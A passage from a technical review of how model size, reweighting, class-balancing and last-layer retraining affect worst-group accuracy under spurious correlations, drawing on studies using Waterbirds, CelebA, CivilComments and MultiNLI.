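Sagawa and colleagues used the logistic loss, which approaches but never reaches zero as an example's score moves further toward the correct label. If the data are separable, multiplying all the weights by a larger number $R$ always lowers the loss, so there is no finite minimum. Unregularised training keeps increasing $R$, and only the direction of the weights converges.

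The effect of reweighting fades as $R$ grows. If an example has margin $m$ and weight $c$ in the loss, its contribution for large $R$ is approximately

$$c\, e^{-Rm} = e^{-R\left(m - \frac{\ln c}{R}\right)} .$$

The weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by $(\ln c)/R$. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land has about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, and $\ln 62$ is about 4.1. The equivalent change in margin is 0.41 when $R$ is 10 and 0.004 when $R$ is 1,000. As $R$ grows, this change approaches zero, and both reweighting and ERM converge to the max-margin classifier.

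When a small model cannot separate the data, however, its loss has a minimum at finite weights, and the examples it gets wrong keep contributing to the loss. If those examples are in the minority groups, reweighting increases their contribution and moves the solution towards the core feature.

This argument holds exactly only for linear classifiers trained to the limit without regularisation. The Waterbirds experiment comes close, since its model was a logistic regression trained on fixed features until convergence with almost no regularisation. The ResNet-10 on CelebA was trained for 50 passes through the data with some regularisation, so the argument applies to it only by analogy.

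### The cost of each feature

Sagawa and colleagues then compared two kinds of classifier that fit all the training data. One ignores the core feature, and the other ignores the spurious feature.

Proposition 1 concerns the classifier that uses the shortcut. When the spurious feature has little noise, a moderate weight on it is enough to classify all majority examples correctly. The same weight gives the minority examples the wrong label, so the classifier has to memorise them. For large enough $N$, there is a classifier of this kind with

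$$\|w^{\text{use-spu}}\|^2 \leq \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

for some constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. The proof builds one explicitly. It sets the spurious weight to about 1.31, which gives every majority example a score of at least 1.05 in the right direction. A minority example can get up to 1.58 in the wrong direction, so memorising has to add about 2.61 to bring its score above 1.

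Proposition 2 concerns classifiers that use the core feature. Because this feature is noisy, it points the wrong way for some fraction of examples in every group, and a larger weight on it does not help them. The classifier has to memorise those examples, so for another constant $\gamma_3$,

$$\|w^{\text{use-core}}\|^2 \geq \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2} .$$

The first bound grows with the number of minority examples and the second with the size of the whole training set, $n$. If the minority is small enough, the shortcut gives the smaller norm.

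### A worked example

A count much simpler than the theorem can illustrate the comparison. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, the core feature has a noise variance of 1, and the spurious feature has no noise. The count adds one unit of memorisation for each example that a feature gets wrong, and leaves out margins, weight size and classifiers that combine both features.

A core feature with mean 1 and variance 1 falls below zero with probability 15.9%, so a model that uses it must memorise about 159 examples in a training set of 1,000. The shortcut is wrong only on the minority examples, so it requires less memorisation if there are 50 of them, but the core feature has the advantage if there are 500. The two require equal memorisation when the minority makes up about 16% of the data.

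The noise in the core feature also matters. If its variance were 0.25, the core feature would be wrong on only about 23 of the 1,000 examples, and the shortcut would require more memorisation than the core feature even with a minority of 50.

### The theorem

Theorem 1 turns this reasoning into a guarantee about the max-margin classifier. It requires the following:

- The majority fraction $p_{\text{maj}} = n_{\text{maj}}/n$ is at least $1 - 1/2001$.
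- There are at least 100 minority examples.
- The core feature is noisy: $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 \geq 1$.
- The spurious feature is nearly noiseless: $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \leq 1/(16 \log 100\, n_{\text{maj}})$.
- The noise vectors are not too long: $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \leq n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$. Longer ones would make memorising too cheap to influence the solution.

Under these conditions, for all $N$ above some $N_0$, the worst-group error of the max-margin classifier is with high probability at least 2/3, which is worse than random guessing.

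The second half of the theorem covers the smallest model, with $N = 0$, trained on the reweighted loss. Its worst-group error is below 1/4 when $p_{\text{maj}} = 1 - 1/2001$, $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 = 1$, $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 = 0$ and the numbers of majority and minority examples both go to infinity. Reweighting makes the spurious attribute agree and disagree with the label equally often, so in the limit the best weight for it is zero, and the model's error is the 15.9% that comes from using the core feature alone.

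A classifier can also combine the two features, so the full proof covers mixtures. It first shows that the max-margin classifier memorises at most 0.5% of majority examples, because memorising more would give it a larger norm than the shortcut solution. Relying on the core feature alone would require memorising at least 16%. The classifier must therefore put considerable weight on the spurious feature, which leads to errors on new minority examples.

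The theorem's conditions are far more extreme than those in the benchmarks. They imply at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, compared with 19 in Waterbirds. With 100 minority examples, the core feature must also have about 270 times the noise variance of the spurious one. The theorem shows that the mechanism can cause the harm, but it does not apply directly to Waterbirds or CelebA. The simulations covered milder conditions.

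### When size harms and when it helps

In the simulations, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the explicit noise features with random projections, as on Waterbirds, and again used the reweighted loss. Each of 3,000 training examples had 100 core and 100 spurious coordinates. By default, the majority fraction was 90% and the noise variance was 100 for each core coordinate and 1 for each spurious coordinate. They called the ratio of the two variances the spurious-core information ratio,

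$$r_{\text{s:c}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2},$$

which was therefore 100. A higher ratio means that the spurious feature is clearer relative to the core feature.

The results resembled those on the real datasets. An under-parameterised model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers removed the information from the spurious coordinates, an over-parameterised model did best, so larger size did harm only when those coordinates were informative.

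They then varied one property of the data at a time:

| Change to the training data | Effect of size on worst-group error |
|---|---|
| Higher majority fraction | more harmful |
| Majority fraction of 50% | helps: over-parameterised models beat all smaller ones |
| Higher information ratio | more harmful |
| Information ratio well below 1 | helps |
| Spurious information removed | helps |

Larger models had lower average error in every case. A higher information ratio barely affected the small models but made the large ones worse on the minority groups, which fits the idea that only the large ones were using the shortcut. A higher majority fraction made both worse on those groups.

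The simple count from the worked example matches the simulations fairly well. Averaging 100 core coordinates with variance 100 gives a core feature with variance 1, which is wrong on about 476 of the 3,000 examples. The shortcut requires less memorisation than this at a majority fraction of 90%, where the minority has 300 examples, but more at 50%, where it has 1,500. At a majority fraction of 90%, the count predicts that the two features require equal memorisation at an information ratio of about 2. In the simulations, small models outperformed large ones only at ratios of 1 or more.

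In the data model used by Sagawa and colleagues, the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature, but the two are equally easy to compute. They point out that a network may instead rely on a real shortcut because it is easier to compute. For example, a forest background may be simpler to detect than the shape of a bird, even if shape is the more reliable guide. Real groups may also differ in other ways, such as the number of wrong labels. We cannot tell from the simulations how much of the harm on Waterbirds or CelebA comes from each cause.

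### Subsampling and regularisation

The memorisation account suggests discarding majority examples as a remedy, though this looks wasteful. In the worked example with 50 minority examples, subsampling leaves 50 majority examples. The core feature is then wrong on about 16 of the remaining 100 examples, and the shortcut is wrong on 50. Reweighting keeps all 1,000 examples, so a classifier that fits them all still has to memorise as many as before.

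Sagawa and colleagues found that subsampling reversed the effect of size. On CelebA, Waterbirds and the simulated data, larger models trained on subsampled data had lower average error and lower worst-group error.

| CelebA | Share of training data | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, reweighting | 100% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Over-parameterised model, subsampling | 3.4% | 11.1% | 15.1% |
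| Over-parameterised model, ERM | 100% | 4.6% | over 50% |

This is the strongest experimental support for the account. Earlier work on imbalanced data had concluded that reweighting was usually at least as good as subsampling, and the max-margin argument explains why the two differ in large models. With subsampling, however, the average error on CelebA is more than twice that of the large ERM model.

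Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, also helps reweighted models. Sagawa and colleagues increased the penalty until even the large models no longer fitted every training example. Their worst-group error then fell, but their average error rose. This is consistent with the max-margin argument, since reweighting regains its effect when the weights stay small and some training errors remain.

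Larger models did not always do better with regularisation. With a penalty strength of 0.1, a small model still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA and on the simulated data, while larger models seemed to do better on Waterbirds. With a strength of 10, larger models also did better on the simulated data. The experiments did not include that setting on CelebA because of the computation required.

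### Why the results under ERM do not conflict

Pham and colleagues found in 2021 that size did no harm under ERM and sometimes helped. The two studies differ in three ways.

| | Sagawa and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | reweighted by group | ERM |
| What grew | width of a ResNet-10; number of random projections | depth or width of several image networks and BERT |
| Pre-training | fixed pre-trained features on Waterbirds; none reported for the ResNet-10 | fine-tuned pre-trained models, and models trained from scratch |

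The difference in loss is enough to explain the apparent conflict. Sagawa and colleagues also trained their own models with ERM, so the two losses can be compared directly. With ERM, worst-group error was high at every model size (above 50% on CelebA, about 44% on Waterbirds and above 48% on the simulated data). Reweighting greatly reduced this error in small models, but most of the benefit disappeared as the models grew. On Waterbirds, the best reweighted model that fitted all the training data had a worst-group error of 42.4%, only slightly lower than with ERM.

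Reweighting gives small models an advantage on minority groups, and large models lose it. ERM models are trained without reweighting and don't have this advantage, so the finding does not mean that a large ERM model does worse on minority groups than a small one.

The data model helps explain why small ERM models do badly. Suppose that 90% of examples are in the majority, the core feature has a variance of 1, the spurious feature has no noise, and there are no noise features, so the model can't memorise examples. With unlimited data, ERM still gives the spurious feature a weight of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, compared with 2 for the core feature, because using the spurious feature lowers the average loss. The resulting classifier gets about 54% of minority examples wrong.

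Pham and colleagues independently repeated the ResNet-10 experiment with ERM. Worst-group error on both CelebA tasks fell slightly as width increased and then levelled off, near 50% for hair colour. With reweighting, the hair colour error had risen from 25.6% to over 60%.

The other two differences matter for a separate question, why size sometimes helped Pham and colleagues' pre-trained models. Enlarging a layer of random projections adds capacity for memorising but does not change the features that go into it. A deeper pre-trained network can also supply better core features. In the data model, this would lower the noise in the core feature and reduce the memorisation it requires, although neither team tested this directly.

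Later papers that cite the 2020 result do not always mention the loss. For example, *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) summarises the result as a harmful effect of model size without saying that the models used reweighting. This omission makes the two studies look contradictory.

### Theory for other ways of fitting the data

Theorem 1 covers only the max-margin classifier. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no training method can fit all the data and still avoid the shortcut. The title refers to "benign overfitting", the finding that models often generalise well to ordinary test data even when they fit every training example.

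They considered a linear classifier and two training sets, or environments, such as data from two hospitals. Labels are equally often 1 and −1, and inputs follow

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c + y\theta\mu_s, \; \sigma^2 I).$$

The core direction $\mu_c$ is the same in every environment. The spurious direction $\mu_s$ is orthogonal to $\mu_c$, and its relation to the label depends on $\theta$, which differs between environments. In the first environment, $\theta_1 = 1$. The robust error is the highest error over all $\theta$ between −1 and 1, so a classifier can keep it low only by giving little weight to the spurious direction.

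The theorem requires more than 65 examples from each environment and a second value $\theta_2$ that is not too far below zero. It then states that there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of input dimensions larger than the number of examples for which three things hold, each with probability at least 99%:

1. A simple classifier can separate the training data.
2. Any learned classifier that separates them with more than a chosen positive margin has a robust error of at least 1/2. The chosen margin can be arbitrarily small.
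3. A two-stage method that does not have to fit all the data achieves a robust error as low as desired.

The core direction separates the data, so a good separating classifier exists. But the proof treats the directions $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ as random, and in so many dimensions the training data do not contain enough information to tell that classifier from the many bad ones. The two-stage method avoids this problem by first fitting one classifier per environment on half of the data. It then combines the classifiers using two weights, which are too few to memorise the data. It chooses these weights on the other half, requiring positive examples to receive the same average score in both environments.

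This result is more general than Theorem 1 because it does not depend on the training method, and for suitable signal strengths it holds even when both environments have the same number of examples. However, it establishes only that such settings exist. When the environments are balanced and the margin is small, it holds only if the spurious signal is sufficiently stronger than the core signal.

Wald and colleagues also tested the idea on Waterbirds, with random features from a pre-trained ResNet-18. They added a penalty for differences in the model's false negative rate between the two backgrounds. The penalty reduced the difference in small models but stopped working at around 1,000 features, where the model fitted all the training data. With a version of the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference by an average of 20% at every size.

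### Theory for ERM

Theoretical results for ERM are more mixed. Maity and colleagues studied regression with two groups that have the same distribution of inputs but a different relation between input and output. Their model passes the input through a fixed random layer and trains only the output weights, one per random feature. The numbers of features, examples and input dimensions grow in proportion. They report that over-parameterisation improves or stabilises performance on the minority group in this setting. In a plain linear model, which they tried first, over-parameterisation made minority predictions worse when the signal was strong relative to the noise.

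Their setting is closer to two populations that need different predictions than to birds on the wrong background, because it has no separate spurious feature and nothing in an input indicates its group.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analysed ERM with distinct core and spurious features. They measured reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the core part of each input with an unrelated one and leaving the spurious part unchanged, for example by swapping a boat for a truck against the same background. If the model's output still varies with the original label, the background must be responsible.

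For plain linear regression with more examples than input dimensions and no regularisation, this measure is zero on average. It becomes positive with ridge regularisation, a penalty on the squared weights, because splitting the weight between two correlated features gives a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. Suppose the core and spurious features each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and only the core feature determines the label. With unlimited data and no penalty, their weights are 1 and 0. With a penalty strength of 0.1, they become about 0.81 and 0.14.

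The main result on size is that a very wide random-feature model behaves like linear regression with ridge regularisation, even if nobody adds a penalty. The strength of the equivalent penalty is

$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d\,\tilde{\mu}^2}{\mu_1^2\, n} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\, p}\,\lambda ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the actual penalty, $n$ the number of examples, $p$ the number of random features and $2d$ the number of input dimensions. The constants $\mu_1$ and $\tilde{\mu}$ measure the linear and non-linear parts of the model's activation function, the function applied to each random feature. The result requires $p$ to grow faster than $n \log^4 n$, $n$ to grow in proportion to $d$, an odd non-linear activation function, and data without heavy tails.

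When $\lambda$ is zero, the first term remains, so the wide model can still rely on a spurious correlation that unregularised linear regression would drop. How much it does so depends on the activation function. In a simulation with 2,000 examples, a model with the common tanh function relied on the spurious feature without an explicit penalty, while one with a nearly linear function hardly did.

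The first term does not contain $p$, so once an unregularised model is wide enough for Bombari and Mondelli's theorem to apply, making it wider should not change how much it relies on the shortcut. This is consistent with Pham and colleagues' finding that results changed little with size for networks trained from scratch. However, the theorem does not cover those networks, which learned all their layers and solved classification tasks.

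## How far does the effect of size depend on the way a model is trained?

Increasing the size of the same pre-trained models can raise, lower or barely change their accuracy on the worst group, depending on how training handles classes of unequal size. LaBonte and colleagues showed this in 2024 by fine-tuning image and text classifiers of many sizes. Other experiments suggest that a poor training method does much of its harm in a network's final classifier and leaves the network's features largely intact.

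### Three ways to balance the classes

Reweighting by group and group DRO require group labels, which are often unavailable. Class-balancing needs only the class labels, which every classification dataset has. LaBonte and colleagues compared three methods:

- **Subsetting** is subsampling by class. It picks the examples to discard at random, once, before training starts.
- **Upsampling** keeps all the data but changes how often training draws each example. For every draw, it picks a class with equal probability and then a random example from that class.
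- **Upweighting** is reweighting by class. The weight on the smaller class is the ratio of the class sizes.

The class ratio is 3.31 landbirds to one waterbird in Waterbirds, 5.71 non-blond people to one blond person in CelebA, and 7.85 non-toxic comments to one toxic comment in CivilComments. MultiNLI already has balanced classes.

On average, upsampling and upweighting give each example the same influence. Subsetting also gives the classes equal influence, but with fewer examples.

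### Why upsampling and upweighting collapse

LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned their largest ConvNeXt-V2 image network on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT-base on CivilComments. They trained until the training loss was almost zero, which on CelebA took about three times as many steps as usual. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy with classes balanced by upsampling or upweighting fell sharply during training and ended no higher than without balancing.

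They believe that the models overfit the minority group within the smaller class, which in CelebA is blond men. If one pass draws as many images as the training set contains, upsampling shows the model each image of a blond person about 3.4 times per pass, or 67 times over the experiment's 20 passes, and each image of a non-blond person only about 12 times in total. The model can therefore memorise the 1,387 training images of blond men but may still classify blond men in new images as non-blond.

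This explanation fits the memorisation argument of Sagawa and colleagues, but LaBonte and colleagues did not test it directly. Balancing the groups instead of the classes doesn't prevent the problem. Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, a master's thesis by one of LaBonte's co-authors, reports a similar collapse on CelebA and CivilComments with either upsampling or upweighting by group, and on MultiNLI with upweighting.

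### Why subsetting hurts on Waterbirds and helps on CelebA

Subsetting avoids this repetition, but its effect depends on which groups lose examples. The table shows the expected group sizes after subsetting, calculated from the class sizes.

| Group | Examples before | Examples after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1,057 | 73.0% | 47.5% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 56 | 3.8% | 2.5% |
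| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 22.0% | 47.5% |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 12,550 | 44.0% | 25.9% |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 11,717 | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 22,880 | 14.1% | 47.1% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 | 0.9% | 2.9% |

In Waterbirds, the larger class, landbirds, contains a small minority group of landbirds on water. Subsetting cuts the landbirds by a factor of 3.31, which reduces this group from 184 to about 56. It also makes a water background a better shortcut, because the share of birds on water that are waterbirds rises from 85% to 95%. Subsetting had by far the lowest worst-group accuracy of the balancing methods on this dataset.

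LaBonte and colleagues attribute the harm to the smaller share of landbirds on water. That cannot be the whole explanation, because upsampling produces the same shares on average. Unlike upsampling, subsetting also reduces the number of distinct training images, discarding 128 of the 184 landbirds on water.

In CelebA, the larger class is people who are not blond. About half are women and half are men, so the class has no small group. Subsetting removes people only from this class and keeps every blond man, so blond men's share of the training data more than triples. The proportion of men who are not blond falls from 98% to 89%, which makes being male a weaker shortcut for predicting hair colour. Subsetting gave the best result on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%.

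The researchers also combined the two approaches in a method called mixture balancing, which discards part of the larger class and then upsamples the remaining data. On Waterbirds, the best version left two landbirds for every waterbird, which keeps about 111 landbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for upsampling alone, a small difference for an average over three runs. Mixture balancing also did best on CivilComments, where a ratio of three to one gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%.

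### Worst-group accuracy by size

To study size, LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six versions of ConvNeXt-V2, with 3.4 million to 87.7 million parameters, and five versions of BERT, with 4.4 million to 109 million. All versions within each family had the same pre-training data.

With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally did better on the worst group. The gains, apparently in percentage points, were up to 12% for models that fitted all the training data and up to 40% for models that did not. Zhang reports that on Waterbirds with mixture balancing, accuracy rose from 69.2% for the smallest ConvNeXt-V2 to 81.1% for the largest, a gain of 11.9 points.

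Without balancing, or with the wrong balancing method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew. The clearest declines were on CivilComments. According to Zhang, scaling on unbalanced data can lower worst-group accuracy by more than 10%. Average training accuracy rose with size regardless of the balancing method, so it did not reveal these declines.

The effect of increasing model size beyond the interpolation threshold varied by dataset. Worst-group accuracy kept rising well beyond the threshold on Waterbirds and CelebA, but fell slightly after it on CivilComments. No version of BERT fitted all the training data in MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy increased greatly with model size.

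The 40% gain probably comes from MultiNLI. If so, size helped most on the one dataset where ordinary ERM was enough without class-balancing. This agrees with Pham and colleagues' finding that larger pre-trained BERT models did better on MultiNLI under ERM. On the other datasets, the balancing method mattered much more.

It is unclear why CivilComments behaved differently from the two image datasets. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that Waterbirds and CelebA may have a more favourable spurious-core information ratio, the measure from Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, but nobody has measured this ratio on the real datasets well enough to settle the question. CivilComments also differs from the image datasets in the type of data and the type of network used, so the difference in behaviour may have little to do with the groups.

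### The ResNet experiment with balanced classes

Pham and colleagues did not balance the classes, which might have affected their results. LaBonte and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNets from 18 to 152 layers, using their own training settings, and compared runs with and without class-balancing.

On Waterbirds, balancing made the gain from size much larger. On CelebA, it greatly raised worst-group accuracy at every size but did not change the effect of size, so larger ResNets still had no advantage. A study that uses only ERM can therefore underestimate the benefit of size on one dataset and describe it correctly on another.

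The CelebA result also depends on the family of models. Larger ConvNeXt-V2 models did improve on CelebA with suitable balancing. The ConvNeXt-V2 family covers a wider range of sizes than the ResNets (11.2 million to 58.1 million parameters) and differs in architecture and pre-training method. The experiments do not show which of these differences matters.

### Retraining the last layer

A larger model may do better on the worst group because it has learned better features, or because its final classifier uses its features better. We can tell these apart by keeping the features fixed and replacing the classifier.

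Most classification networks consist of a feature extractor $e$, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a last layer $h$, which computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. The full model is $m(x) = h(e(x))$. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a procedure called deep feature reweighting, which works as follows:

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the feature extractor fixed.
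3. Take held-out data with group labels and subsample it so that every group is the same size.
4. Compute the features of these examples and train a new linear classifier on them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced subsets, and average the weights of the ten classifiers.

In the balanced data, the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, so using it does little to improve the new classifier's predictions. If worst-group accuracy is high after retraining, the features must already have contained enough information about the core feature.

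*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used this procedure to measure feature quality. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 trained with ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, while one trained with group DRO reached 90.6%. Retraining the last layer brought the ERM model to 91.1% and the group DRO model to 90.0%, so group DRO's original advantage came from its last layer rather than from better features. On all six of the study's datasets, methods that use group or class information during training improved on ERM by at most one or two points once the last layer of every model was retrained.

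### How features vary between models

Izmailov and colleagues then compared a wide range of image networks. In addition to Waterbirds and CelebA, they used satellite photographs labelled by land use and grouped by world region, and chest X-rays labelled for a collapsed lung. The spurious feature in the X-rays is a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

For each dataset, the table gives the slope and $r^2$ of a straight line fitted to a plot with the original model's average accuracy on data like its training data on the horizontal axis and worst-group accuracy after retraining on the vertical axis. The slope is how many points worst-group accuracy rises for each additional point of average accuracy, and $r^2$ is the share of the variation in worst-group accuracy that the line accounts for.

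| Dataset | Networks | Slope | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 78 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Satellite photographs | 40 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 40 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

For the X-rays, the study used AUC instead of worst-group accuracy. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

On the first three datasets, networks with higher average accuracy also had better core features. The relationship was weak for the X-rays, where retraining often failed to improve the original model. Izmailov and colleagues take this as a sign that the original last layer already weighted the features well.

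Before retraining, worst-group accuracy was a poorer guide to the quality of the features. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the highest worst-group accuracy before retraining, 51%, with an average accuracy of 95.45%. ConvNeXt XLarge had a higher average accuracy, 96.2%, and did better after retraining.

The straight lines in these plots show that better classifiers tend to have better core features, but they do not isolate the effect of size, because the networks also differ in architecture, pre-training data and pre-training method.

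### The role of pre-training

Pre-training made a large difference even with the same architecture. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 trained from random parameters reached a worst-group accuracy of 56% after last-layer retraining, compared with 94% for one pre-trained on labelled ImageNet-1K images. The figures were 28% and 44% on the satellite photographs, but 86% and 88% on CelebA, which has many more training images than Waterbirds.

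Fine-tuning on Waterbirds often added little. Izmailov and colleagues took a pre-trained ResNet-50 and, without fine-tuning it on Waterbirds, trained only a new last layer on balanced validation data. It reached 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they fine-tuned the whole network before training the last layer. For ConvNeXt Large, pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-22k, the figures were 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it.

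ImageNet-22k includes many of the bird types in Waterbirds, so networks pre-trained on it had already learned to recognise them. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning, especially after large-scale pre-training. The same caution applies to studies of model size, because a larger network may do well on Waterbirds simply by retaining more of what it learned about birds in pre-training.

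### Does size improve the features?

The best-matched evidence comes from a version of the repeated ResNet experiment in which LaBonte and colleagues froze the pre-trained networks and trained only the last layer. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds still rose much more steeply with size when they used class-balancing than when they did not. The networks had the same pre-training data, so this result suggests that larger ResNets start out with better features for this task.

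The last layer receives 512 features in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 but 2,048 in the deeper networks, so the classifier in this test also has more capacity in those networks. An improvement from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 could therefore partly reflect more features rather than better ones. Comparisons between ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 avoid this problem.

The classifier can also account for part of the difference between two models. On Waterbirds, ConvNeXt Large had a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% with ERM, about 20 points above Izmailov and colleagues' ResNet-50. After last-layer retraining, it reached 97.2% and the gap shrank to about 6 points. But it made roughly a third as many worst-group errors as ResNet-50 both before and after retraining. It also had more pre-training data, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the remaining advantage comes from size.

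### Correcting a large model after training

If the features are good, it should be possible to correct an over-parameterised model without changing how it learns them. In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) proposed two ways to do this. One is to freeze the features and retrain the classifier, for example on data with the large groups subsampled. The other is to keep the whole model and change the threshold at which its score counts as a positive prediction.

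The ordinary rule for two classes predicts "waterbird" when the score $f(x)$ is above zero. The corrected rule uses a separate threshold for each value $a(x)$ of the spurious feature:

$$\text{predict waterbird if } f(x) > t_{a(x)} .$$

Suppose a model gives an average score of 6 to waterbirds on water, 1 to landbirds on water, −1 to waterbirds on land and −6 to landbirds on land. A threshold of zero misclassifies most birds in the minority groups. With a threshold of 3.5 on water and −3.5 on land, the model classifies most birds in every group correctly. These figures are invented, but Menon and colleagues found consistent shifts of this kind between groups in real models' scores.

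Both corrections were competitive with methods that change the training. Larger models could also have lower worst-group error after correction. These results support the view that a large model can fit its whole training set and still learn useful core features, even if its uncorrected predictions follow the shortcut. They are also consistent with the random-projection experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, where increasing model size hurt performance even though the features stayed fixed.

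The corrections need group information. Retraining requires group labels for the held-out data, and the threshold rule also requires knowing the background of every new image. Menon and colleagues say their result holds in certain settings, not for all over-parameterised models.

### What last-layer retraining can miss

Last-layer retraining had also seemed to help when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, which would make the method harder to interpret as a measure of features. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that better group balance explains most of the benefit. They varied the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the training and held-out data, while keeping the total amount of data constant.

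Retraining the last layer significantly improved on ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it made the model worse when they were less balanced. Two studies that retrain the last layer on differently balanced data can therefore reach different conclusions about the same features.

Hill and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer can undo damage from a poor balancing method. A ResNet-50 trained on CelebA with upweighting did very badly on the worst group. Retraining its last layer on class-balanced data brought it to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM model, so its features were evidently still usable.

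A network may have learned the core feature even if retraining its last layer gives a poor result. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. They trained a classifier on features selected from all layers and obtained significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. If networks of different depths discard different amounts of information, results from the last layer alone could misrepresent the effect of size.

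LaBonte and colleagues found another difference between groups that class-balancing does not remove. Within each class, the minority group's features almost always spread at least as widely as the majority group's in their direction of greatest variation, which may make the minority group's examples harder to classify with a single linear boundary. In 9 of 12 runs, the class with the largest difference in spread also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. However, they measured this at only one size of ConvNeXt-V2 and one of BERT, so their results cannot explain the trends with size.

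### Early stopping

Two studies can also reach different conclusions about the effect of size because they stop training at different points. Early stopping means keeping the version of the model that did best on validation data during training. LaBonte and colleagues trained without it because they wanted to measure the full effect of overfitting. They note that well-tuned early stopping seems to reduce the collapse under upsampling and upweighting.

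The choice of when to stop training could reverse the result of a comparison between model sizes. In an invented example with upweighting, a large model reaches a worst-group accuracy of 80% after three passes through the data and then falls to 50%, while a small model rises slowly to 70% and stays there. A study that uses early stopping would find the large model 10 points better, and one that trains to completion would find it 20 points worse.

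Early stopping seems to affect the last layer more than the features. Izmailov and colleagues found that models trained with and without early stopping had similar worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining, even where accuracy had fallen a lot during training. They infer that networks may give more weight to spurious features late in training while preserving information about core features. Comparisons of model sizes after last-layer retraining should therefore depend less on when training stopped.

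### Tuning with group labels

Early stopping also requires a criterion for when to stop. Choosing the point with the best average accuracy requires no group labels, but it may favour a model that relies on the shortcut. An alternative is to choose the point with the best worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation set even if the training method itself needs none.

The same choice arises for learning rates, regularisation and balancing ratios. LaBonte and colleagues contrast their results with those of Idrissi and colleagues (2022), who obtained good results with upsampling on the same datasets after extensive tuning with group labels. LaBonte and colleagues used standard settings without early stopping, and upsampling collapsed. Both results can be correct, because the earlier study measured how well a method can do with group information, while LaBonte and colleagues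 measured how well it does without it.

Pham and colleagues' experiments have the weakness of using the same settings for every model size, which tuning each size separately avoids. But if researchers tune for worst-group accuracy, their choice of settings is noisy when the smallest validation group has few examples, as in CelebA, whose validation set has only 182 blond men.

Researchers can sometimes choose a good balancing method without group labels. LaBonte and colleagues also selected among their methods by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, this led to the same choices as worst-group accuracy, including the same mixture ratios, so their best results did not depend on access to group labels. They tested this only for the balancing method, not for the learning rate or the length of training.

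## When a small model fails, is its capacity to blame?

A small model can fail on the minority groups even though it is large enough to represent the core rule. In several experiments, the same small network succeeded or failed depending on its training data or settings. Worst-group accuracy alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model is too small.

### Three explanations and their controls

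A small model's failure has several possible explanations, and each needs its own control. The model may be unable to represent the core rule, meaning that no setting of its parameters computes it. A suitable setting may exist, but training does not find it because the shortcut is easier to learn. The small model may also have had less data than the larger ones, or a learning rate, regularisation strength or training length that did not suit it.

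| Explanation | Control | Informative result |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot represent the core rule | train the same model with the shortcut absent or uninformative | success rules the explanation out |
| Training does not find the rule | keep the model and vary the shortcut's strength, the starting parameters or the length of training | success in some runs supports the explanation |
| The data or settings disadvantage the small model | give all sizes the same data and tune each size separately | a smaller gap between sizes supports the explanation |

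If a small model succeeds once the shortcut is removed, that is clear evidence that it has enough capacity. Failure is harder to interpret, because training may have missed a solution the model could represent. BERT-base passed a similar test when McCoy and colleagues added counterexamples to its training data.

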